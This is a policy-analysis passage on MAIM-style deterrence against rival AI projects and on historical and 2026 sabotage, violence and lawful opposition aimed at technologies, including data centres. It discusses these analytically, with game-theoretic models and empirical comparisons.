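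Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, that even a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, a stage they call an intelligence recursion. The research would run at machine speed, so the leader could pull far ahead before anyone caught up.

They also think sabotage is easier than defence. Large data centres are hard to hide, and protecting them would take a lot of time and money that the developer would rather spend on research.

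Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks to kinetic attacks, and then wider hostilities. A state would start low on the ladder to give its rival a chance to back down. Meanwhile, the two governments would discuss what each would not tolerate and, ideally, let each other inspect their data centres.

Even if MAIM worked, it would slow only part of AI development, which is much less than stopping all frontier training. It mainly targets the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat would push developers towards less risky methods. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the same strategy also involves countries staying competitive in AI.

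### What deterrence needs

Deterrence by denial makes an action likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that a would-be invader expects to lose. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that the other side would suffer even if its action succeeded, such as sanctions after a successful invasion. A threat to wreck a dangerous AI project is deterrence by denial, while a threat to attack something unrelated to AI in response is deterrence by punishment.

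*Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher also work, sets out what either kind requires. There has to be a red line that the rival must cross to reach the forbidden goal. The threatening state has to communicate that line clearly and notice when the rival crosses it. It also needs the means and the will to respond, and the rival has to believe that it has both. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's leaders must give at least some thought to harms and gains.

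His example is American policy on Taiwan. Everyone would notice an invasion, and China knows that American forces could intervene, so the main doubt is whether they would. With AI, the critics of MAIM doubt nearly every condition on the list.

### Seeing how far a rival has got

Governments can count a rival's data centres and chips, but these are an unreliable guide to how capable its AI is. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model. It surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because the Chinese company had built it with far less money and equipment than its American competitors used. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report, and they would have to watch a dozen or more companies, some with many sites. The spying could raise tensions too, since an agent who can measure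 a rival's progress can often steal the technology.

A government that misjudged another country's AI progress might miss a breakthrough and end up facing a dominant rival, or it might attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would detect this nine times out of ten but would also raise a false alarm in one out of every ten years when the rival was not close. Only about a third of alarms would then be correct (0.045 out of 0.14), so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not close to superintelligence.

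Arnold fears that such uncertainty would push both sides to strike early. Each would reason that the other might attack as soon as it suspected a breakthrough, so attacking first was safer than waiting.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Their proposal would at least give states a reason to talk and allow inspections. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM causes the problem, but it does not show that a threat based on bad information would make anyone hold back.

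Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular. States need inspections to know when to carry out the threat of sabotage, but the proposal relies on that threat to obtain the inspections. A state could avoid this circularity by threatening a target other than a dangerous AI project, but that would look more like blackmail, and the other side would have good reason to resist it.

### Where to draw the line

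The clearest red line in MAIM is the recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks this line comes far too late. A company would approach it gradually, giving AI a little more of the research each month, and no single month would look different enough from the last to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Once the research was fully automated, there might be too little time to notice and respond.

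Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which is long enough to intervene. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never did.

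These examples show that a vague line can deter. But in both, the forbidden act is easy to notice because it causes a national blackout or puts a jet in the wrong airspace. It is harder to notice a company handing more of its research over to AI, because this happens inside the company's own computers. The state making the threat would have to judge from a distance whether its rival had crossed a line that neither had clearly defined.

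Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of enough of them to train a frontier model. Other countries could monitor these more easily. But an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, and a rival would have to give up far more than it would under MAIM.

### When a state would race anyway

Even a clear red line won't stop a state that expects to gain more by crossing it than it expects to lose. Let G be the gain from winning the race, and L the loss from an attack and any fighting that follows, both compared with holding back. If q is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the state does better by racing when

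(1 − q) × G > q × L

In other words, it races if q is less than G/(G + L). The table shows how likely sabotage must be to succeed for the threat to deter it, assuming that winning is worth 100 units.

| Loss if sabotage succeeds | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 20 (the wasted investment) | 83% |
| 100 (a limited conflict as well) | 50% |
| 400 (a major war) | 20% |

Denial works by raising q, and punishment by raising L. Abecassis doubts that denial would be enough, because sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. Suppose an attack is certain but has only a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, and the state would lose only the 20 units it had invested if the project were stopped. Racing is still worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 units, so the threat would not make the state hold back. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China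 commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, that a state loses its AI project just as surely by giving it up as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the state risks little by trying, which makes deterrence look harder still. In the example, L would be close to zero, and only near-certain failure would deter the state.

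Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even if the rival keeps going. The rival has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If it ignores every warning, other states learn how determined it is and can justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected this response. But stronger measures raise L, so to deter a determined state, other states would have to move from denial towards punishment, and perhaps war.

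The example also leaves out what the rival is doing. *Against racing to AGI* puts numbers on the prisoner's dilemma behind the usual case for racing. Each state gets 3 units if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so each does better by racing. (The paper uses these numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact amounts are arbitrary.)

Now suppose that each state expects to lose something to sabotage if it races. If the expected loss is less than 1 unit, both states still race. If it is more than 2, both hold back. Between 1 and 2, each holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. Sabotage could do more if it also protected a state that held back while its rival raced. If that state got 1 unit instead of nothing, any expected loss above 1 would make both hold back. This is probably the best argument for MAIM, because a state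 that can reliably stop its rival doesn't need to race to be safe.

Game theorists call the middle case, in which each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other, a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that some researchers think the AI race is already a trust dilemma, because racing harms both sides by raising the risk of a great-power war or a loss of control. If they are right, each state has a reason to hold back even without the threat of sabotage, as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

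*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It first considers a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of making the attempt. If the strike has a 10 per cent chance of success, winning has to be worth at least nine times the damage from nuclear retaliation, so both sides wait. The paper argues that waiting isn't safe in a race to human-level AI, because the winner would dominate everyone else, and if it lost control of its AI, the state that waited would suffer too. Threats do little to restrain a state that expects to lose everything by waiting. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that coming second is almost as bad as being destroyed, which many of MAIM's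 critics reject.

### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Sabotage is also risky for the state that carries it out, so its rival may doubt that it would go ahead. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find each of these conditions missing or doubtful for AI. They add that the target can threaten the saboteur with retaliation. In 2018 the first Trump administration said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance in AI than to risk nuclear war.

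Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the logic of MAD backwards. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because each side could retaliate after any attack, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, states have to be ready to attack first, based on evidence that will be hard to interpret. He and his RAND colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubt that either country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related sites without using nuclear weapons. And a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

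Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, so it doesn't need a guaranteed way to retaliate, and the threat can deter even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor, and a rival that threatens to sabotage it as defending itself. They expect other governments to accept this as the danger becomes clearer, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence.

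Denial doesn't require retaliation, but the victim of sabotage may retaliate anyway. The comparison with Iran is weakest here, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and the leading AI powers have them. If the attacker's identity stays secret, the victim may blame the wrong country, and it has nobody to negotiate with about preventing the next attack.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that nobody knows yet. Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the country making the threat:

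1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 per cent likely, in his estimate).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI in the way its supporters describe.

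How much China has to fear depends partly on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks this would be very hard, because an attacker that missed even a few dozen warheads would face terrible retaliation. The threat to China also depends on how fast AI improves. China won't notice the danger in time if progress is too fast, and can keep up without sabotage if it is too slow. Delaney thinks progress will probably fall between these extremes, with the critical stage lasting months to years.

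China's leaders would also have to take the danger seriously. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. The American response would depend on whether training could continue at protected or scattered sites and whether China offered to limit its own AI in return. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, it would be much more likely to start a war than to get an agreement.

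Delaney's estimate of 60 per cent for effective action by China looks high for anything short of war. Even if a country lost 90 per cent of its compute in a single attack, a model due in a year would arrive only about four months late, provided the country kept adding chips at the recent global rate. A six-month delay would probably require repeated attacks. But Delaney's definition counts only delays caused by attacks, so it leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which the threat alone is enough.

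The total is also sensitive to small changes in the odds. If each claim were 80 per cent likely, the total would be 51 per cent, and if each were 50 per cent likely, it would be 13 per cent. People who agreed on all the odds could still disagree about whether to encourage MAIM. Someone who thinks AI can't be made safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear winter would not.

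### Where governments and strategists stand in 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be holding back because of threats from the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that President Trump insists the United States leads China in AI and will continue to do so, and finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr says Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A government that sees the competition this way has little reason to threaten sabotage. OpenAI and Anthropic did delay some training in 2026, but they cited their own security and safety problems.

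*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the United States or China would go to war over an activity that looks harmless, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. The threat would then be most believable when the least time remained to act on it. A race could also lead to war indirectly, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a source of tension between the two countries.

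The attacks on data centres in 2026 weaken one objection to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney had written that governments consider missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. Since then, Iran has hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and Ukraine has hit data centres in Russia, a nuclear power, without a nuclear response. But these attacks were part of wars that had already begun, and neither attacker said it was trying to stop an AI project, so they are weak evidence that China or the United States would start a war to stop one.

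Researchers at RAND have developed an alternative to MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to make an attack less tempting by dispersing and protecting their equipment. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no country would gain total power in a single moment. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, and say explicitly that their strategy does not restrict the pace of progress.

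This advice conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja don't want states to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see a drastic escalation, because a rival that can no longer stop a project may panic. Mazarr wants the projects protected, because a rival that expects its attack to fail has less reason to try. In the payoff example, protection lowers q, which makes racing more attractive. A country that took RAND's advice might be less likely to suffer an attack, but the threat of one would also do less to slow its AI development.

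## What earlier sabotage campaigns achieved, and how governments and the public reacted

No state has yet attacked a rival's AI project to slow it, and private attacks on AI have been too few to count as a campaign. But people have sabotaged other technologies for more than two hundred years, and most of those technologies spread anyway. Two slowed down where the attacks happened, though it is unclear how much of the slowdown the attacks caused.

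### The Luddites and the Swing riots

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire they mostly attacked knitting frames, which had been invented more than two centuries earlier. They did not object to the frames themselves, but wanted better pay and resented that some employers used them to make shoddy stockings at low wages. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot" in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). Yorkshire is a better test of whether sabotage can slow a new technology, because men who finished woollen cloth by hand there attacked new machines that did the same work.

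The government sent about 12,000 troops to the troubled counties and made frame-breaking a capital crime. The Yorkshire attacks had largely stopped by January 1813, when the authorities hanged 17 men at York. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) cites figures from the time for two kinds of machine that workers hated. According to these figures, the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from five in 1806 to 72 in 1817, and the number of mechanical shears rose from about 100 to 1,462. Some employers may have put off buying machines for a year or two, but growth that fast makes a long delay unlikely.

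The Swing riots of 1830 are the best evidence that sabotage can slow a technology. Farm labourers across England attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. According to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five. Rioters attacked 514 machines in the second half of 1830. About 26 per cent of parishes with threshing machines had riots, compared with 14 per cent of those without.

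Machines and riots might have had a common cause, such as poverty. To check this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, so the soil influenced whether farmers bought one, for reasons that had nothing to do with unrest. Parishes with more heavy clay soil had fewer machines, and they also had fewer riots. (The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues still think that historians have exaggerated the labourers' fear of machines.)

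The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government did not carry out. Yet Hobsbawm and Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), found that threshing machines did not come back on the old scale, and judged the rioters the most successful machine-breakers of the century. Early machines were expensive and unreliable, and winter labour was cheap. A farmer who dismissed his labourers also had to help support them through the local poor-relief tax. Many farmers therefore lost little by going back to hand threshing, and some openly took the labourers' side.

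The length of the delay is less certain. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported in its abstract that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas with riots. In their 2018 policy brief, Caprettini and Voth added that farmers there also avoided other new machines, and that parishes further from the unrest had more patenting. The abstract of the published article no longer mentions a slowdown.

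The finding compares places near the riots with places further away, so even if it holds, it may not show a loss to England as a whole. Inventors moving to quieter counties would produce the same pattern. By the 1850s steam-powered threshing was common, so the delay was probably one or two decades at most, and mainly in the south and east.

The riots may have had a larger effect on politics. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Aidt and Franck, which found that the riots led to a period of institutional reform, and Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832. So a government can crush rioters and still make concessions because of them, although this concession was about voting, and most farm labourers still could not vote.

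### Genetically modified crops in Europe

From the late 1990s, activists in several European countries uprooted or trampled genetically modified (GM) crops in scientific field trials. *Destruction of public and governmental experiments of GMO in Europe* (2012), by the French plant biologist Marcel Kuntz, lists roughly 80 such attacks on trials run by universities and public institutes. It leaves out attacks on company trials, so the total was higher. Losing a trial usually sets research back at least a year, because scientists can't replant until the next season. Slow-growing plants such as vines take longer to replace.

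Farmers in most of Europe still grow almost no GM crops, but regulation and weak demand could explain this even without the vandalism of field trials. European governments stopped approving new GM crops between about 1998 and 2004, and in the same years supermarkets removed GM ingredients because customers did not want them. Companies had little reason to test crops they could neither get approved nor sell.

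Activists also attacked some GM research in the United States, including an arson at Michigan State University in 1999, but regulators kept approving GM crops and most shoppers did not object. By 2012 GM varieties covered about nine-tenths of the country's maize and soya fields. The comparison is rough because American activists attacked less often than European ones, but it suggests that regulation and consumer refusal limited GM crops in Europe more than sabotage did. The chemicals company BASF gave a similar explanation when it moved its plant-science headquarters from Germany to North Carolina in 2012, saying that too many European consumers, farmers and politicians rejected the technology.

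Vandalism probably did more harm to public research, which had small budgets and often studied whether GM crops were safe. When activists threatened a wheat trial at Rothamsted, an English research institute, in 2012, fences and guards cost more than the research. The trial went ahead, but the wheat did not repel aphids in the field as intended.

### Iraq's reactor and Iran's centrifuges

States have sabotaged each other's nuclear programmes, which, like frontier AI, need large, expensive and specialised facilities. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs.

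In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor produced the weapons programme it was meant to prevent. She finds that before the strike, Iraq wanted the option of a bomb but had no organised effort to build one. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme based on enriching uranium. Enrichment was slower and harder than using a reactor, but it was hidden from international inspectors. Dan Reiter, in a 2005 article on the strike, reports that the number of scientists in the programme rose from about 400 to 7,000. Despite much waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme in 1991.

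If Iraq would have used the reactor to build a plutonium bomb by the mid-1980s, as Israel feared, the strike delayed the bomb by several years. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that Iraq would have done so, because the reactor was poorly suited to the purpose and inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it. If she is right, the strike destroyed a facility of limited military use and gave Iraq a reason to pursue a bomb seriously.

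Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly created it, though neither has admitted it. David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed by then.

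Estimates of Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear program range from a two-year delay to a possible net benefit. American officials told the *New York Times* that the delay was 18 months to two years. Jon Lindsay concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Iran suffered only a temporary slowdown, and that the operation demanded skills and intelligence that few states have. Ivanka Barzashka pointed out in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attack. She suggested that the attack might even have helped Iran by leading it to find and fix weaknesses in its plant.

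Albright and Barzashka disagree partly because they measure different things. Albright counted broken centrifuges and stressed that Iran had limited materials for making more. Barzashka looked at how much uranium the plant enriched, which matters more to anyone worried about a bomb. A country with spare centrifuges can lose a tenth of them and still increase its output. Similarly, an AI developer can lose chips and still finish its next model on time.

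The 2015 nuclear agreement reduced the number of centrifuges installed in Iran from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It removed about thirteen times as many as Stuxnet is thought to have destroyed, and inspectors could check that they were gone. Sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, though sanctions probably did more. The agreement did not last either, since the United States left it in 2018 and Iran then resumed expanding its program.

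### When sabotage slowed a technology

Threshing machines and GM crops, the two technologies that did slow down, were both easy to do without. An owner will give up a machine if the expected loss from sabotage is larger than what the machine earns. Let K be the cost of replacing it, S the yearly surplus it earns after all other costs, and p the chance each year that someone destroys it. The owner gives it up if

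p > S / K

A threshing machine that cost £100 and saved £10 a year was not worth keeping if the farmer thought the chance of losing it in any year was above 10 per cent. In the worst-hit counties in the winter of 1830, the chance must have looked much higher.

Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion to build and earns $10 billion a year above its costs. Attackers would have to destroy more than one in five such sites every year before building them became unprofitable. No private attacker is known to have destroyed one. The real surplus is uncertain, and some AI companies may not be earning one yet, but developers bid for chips and buildings as if they expected it to be large. If the AI boom ended, the surplus could become small, as it was for threshing machines.

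A substitute can help a saboteur by making people willing to give up a new technology, or hinder one by giving them another way to develop it. Farmers could go back to the flail and European shoppers could buy ordinary maize, so both could reject the new technology without losing much. Iraq, however, could still pursue a bomb by enriching uranium after it lost the reactor. Many users of AI could go back to doing their work by hand. A frontier developer can't, because training a model requires compute, but it has several ways to make up for lost compute, such as renting chips and using better methods.

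A technology that depends on few sites is easier to attack, but the attacks don't necessarily delay it for longer. Iraq had one main reactor and Iran one main enrichment plant, and both programmes grew after they were attacked. Threshing machines, by contrast, were spread across barns all over England. Caprettini and Voth found records of about 600 of them in advertisements and surveys from 1800 to 1830. These sources must have missed many machines, but 514 attacks probably still reached a substantial share of the total. Thousands of rioters who lived near the machines carried out these attacks. Frontier AI training is more like the nuclear programmes because it is concentrated in a small number of very large clusters. But several rival companies own those clusters, and if one company lost its cluster, the others would carry on.

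Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition of public sympathy. In a late 2025 Ipsos survey, nearly half of Americans did not want a new data centre near them, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. Some of this hostility extends to tolerating sabotage. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a grand jury that refused to indict a man accused of destroying a Flock Safety camera, which uses AI to help police read number plates.

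The campaign against Flock's cameras also suggests why a sympathetic public may not need sabotage. By early September 2026, vandals had destroyed more than 240 of the tens of thousands of cameras. Meanwhile, more than 50 municipalities had cancelled or rejected contracts with Flock. One cancelled contract can remove every camera in a town, and the company can't replace them the next day. The vandalism may have drawn attention to the issue, but where much of the public already agrees with the saboteurs, elected councils can achieve more than sabotage can.

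### What extreme tactics do to public support

Opponents of sabotage often argue that it turns the public against the cause. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff tested this in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In six experiments, they randomly assigned participants to learn about a moderate or an extreme protest. The extreme versions included blocking highways and vandalising property, and the movements included campaigns for animal rights and against abortion. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five they also became less favourable to the cause itself. This happened largely regardless of their politics, mainly because they identified less with the protesters.

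Other groups in the same movement may benefit, though. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested for this radical flank effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group in the movement varied. When the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims did not have this effect without radical tactics.

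The two findings are compatible, since an extreme group can lose support while making moderate groups look reasonable. But these experiments measured small shifts in average ratings just after people had read a short text. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside an experiment, surveying the same people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway for a week. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of the protest, so even this small rise may have had other causes.

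How the public judges moderate AI campaigners depends largely on whether it sees them as separate from extremists. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI and posted regularly in its online forum, according to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). The group distanced itself from the attack, as did many others worried about AI. People who accept that distinction might think better of these moderates, as in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, but people who remember only the man's link to the group would probably think worse of them.

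Participants in the experiments only read about sabotage. None of them lost electricity, hospital records or a job, as people could in a real attack, and none had to decide whether to pass a law. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how voters would respond to a successful attack on a large data centre, and weaker evidence of how a government would.

### The attacks of April 2026

Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) describes two attacks on people in April 2026 that offer some evidence of how governments respond. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son slept, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had backed a $500 million data centre in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning for it five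 days earlier. By late October police had made no arrest.

On 10 April, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting the gate alight. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene and told security staff he intended to burn the building and kill anyone inside. The accused, a 20-year-old from Texas, has pleaded not guilty. Investigators say he carried a document that called for killing AI executives and investors.

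Nobody died in either attack. The Soufan Center, which studies extremism, found a limited but notable number of online messages supporting the man who attacked Altman's home. There were far fewer than after the murder of an American health-insurance executive in 2024.

Companies and police increased security. AlterNet, summarising a report in *The Guardian*, says that major AI firms are hiring counter-terrorism experts and that the FBI has promised to prosecute violent attacks aggressively. Spending on executives' protection was already rising before April. SpaceX, for example, paid $4 million for Elon Musk's security in 2025, twice as much as in 2023.

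Better protection for executives may leave others more exposed. In a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage suggests that attackers will turn to local officials, who have no bodyguards and decide whether a data centre can be built in their town. The shooting in Indianapolis fits this pattern, although one case can't establish a trend.

### The "anti-tech extremism" label

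American security agencies have adopted a new category, "anti-tech extremism". WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of internal reports that use the term repeatedly, although it did not appear in any public material, according to Turning Point's *US Law Enforcement Prepares for “Anti-Tech” Unrest* (2026). The reports came from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) quotes a New York intelligence bureau's warning that AI could lead to "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest".

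Daniel Boguslaw, who wrote the WIRED article, thinks the category covers far more than violence. He told Hedges, in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, that police count as suspicious many activities that peaceful protesters could easily carry out. Hedges connects the label to a presidential memorandum that, he says, tells the Justice Department to target people with anti-capitalist and other disfavoured beliefs. Both are strong critics of the security agencies, but if they are right about the wider policy, the government might have extended its surveillance even without the April attacks.

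A July bulletin from a fusion centre in Orange County, California, supports part of their argument. The centre warned police that council meetings about Flock cameras might attract extremists, while acknowledging that it knew of no specific or credible threat. It told officers to look for signs such as people asking unusual questions, according to Cybernews' *Police warned to watch people opposing Flock cameras at public meetings*. It also listed a large turnout and emotional confrontations among the safety risks, although a large and angry turnout is how residents usually persuade a council to change its mind.

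Companies may also be monitoring their critics. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic is building a system to monitor anti-AI activism. A company has reason to look for threats against its staff, but activists will worry about how broad the monitoring is.

Researchers who study extremism have warned against such overreach. Veilleux-Lepage told The National (2026) that technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists, and criticised the industry's reaction to New York's announced moratorium on data-centre construction. Lubrano said in the same article that people harmed by progress have a right to help shape it, and that listening to them could reduce extremism.

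The most cautious assessment is *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It counts both April attacks as terrorism, but finds no link between the attackers, no organisation directing them, and no sign that independent attackers were inspiring one another. According to Exame's summary, opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism but has not yet produced a wave of it.

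Lubrano had written in May that anti-technology extremism was becoming established as a driver of political violence. The two disagree partly because they count different things. McCabe's definition of terrorism requires an intention to kill, and his study concentrates on the United States, while Lubrano includes sabotage and draws many of his cases from Europe. McCabe's count is probably more useful for judging whether executives are in danger, and Lubrano's for judging the threat to infrastructure.

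McCabe also says that one reason peaceful movements turn violent is the belief that peaceful methods have failed. The African National Congress formed an armed wing in 1961, after South African police had shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government had banned the organisation. By contrast, the movement against nuclear weapons stayed mostly peaceful. McCabe therefore wants the authorities to watch for signs of coordination or copied attacks, and to protect vulnerable people and buildings, without treating peaceful opposition as a sign of radicalisation. If he is right, police who intimidate people at council meetings could make sabotage more likely.

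### What lawful opposition has blocked or delayed

Opponents of data centres have little reason so far to conclude that lawful methods have failed. Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks local opposition in the United States, publishes the most widely quoted figures. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over about two years. *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) put the total for a single quarter at $98 billion.

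AI data center projects cancelled or delayed in 2025 were worth $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. A single three-month period accounted for almost two-thirds of that total. A few very large projects probably account for much of the money. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported that at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, were cancelled or delayed in the first three months of 2026. There were 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Data Center Watch later counted 833 in 49 states.

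Legislators have also responded, filing more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine's House came within one vote of making the state the first to ban new data centres.

The headline figures make the opposition look more successful than it is because they add delayed projects to blocked ones. Tom's Hardware's headline treats all 75 projects as blocked. In the first report, blocked projects made up 28 per cent of the total. If that share held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed about $93 billion. The public summary of the latest report does not say how long a project must wait to count as delayed, so a two-month delay may count the same as a two-year one. The firm sells the project-level data separately.

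It is also hard to say how many of these projects would have opened on time without opposition. In February, Sightline Climate, another research firm, estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the data centres due to open in 2026 would be late (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Developers had planned 140 projects with 16 gigawatts of demand, so five to eight gigawatts would be late if the delayed projects are of average size. Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026). Sightline lists community opposition as a cause of delay alongside shortages of power and grid equipment, and a council's refusal adds little delay if the project had no prospect of electricity anyway.

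Some developers are suing to overturn refusals, and TechRadar reports that they have already won cases. Others can build in a town that wants the tax revenue. Worldwide AI computing capacity has kept growing at about the expected rate, so neither lawful opposition nor sabotage has had a visible effect on the total.

Even with these reservations, lawful opponents have held up far more construction than private saboteurs have. Their methods are also better suited to slowing a growing industry. After a one-off loss of 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, the lag shrinks from 20 days to about eight within a year. If permit refusals kept 5 per cent of all new capacity from being built anywhere, the lag would start near zero, grow towards 20 days and stay there while the refusals continued. This would require opponents to stop developers from moving the refused projects to another state or country.

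## Who bears the costs

When a council refuses a permit for a data centre, the developer loses what it spent on planning and the town forgoes some tax revenue. Sabotage harms a much wider group of people. After the January 2026 attack on Berlin's power supply, the people who lost heat and light were mostly ordinary residents. The group that claimed the attack wrote that it was aiming at the fossil fuel industry and not at citizens, according to the Duitsland Instituut, a Dutch centre for the study of Germany.

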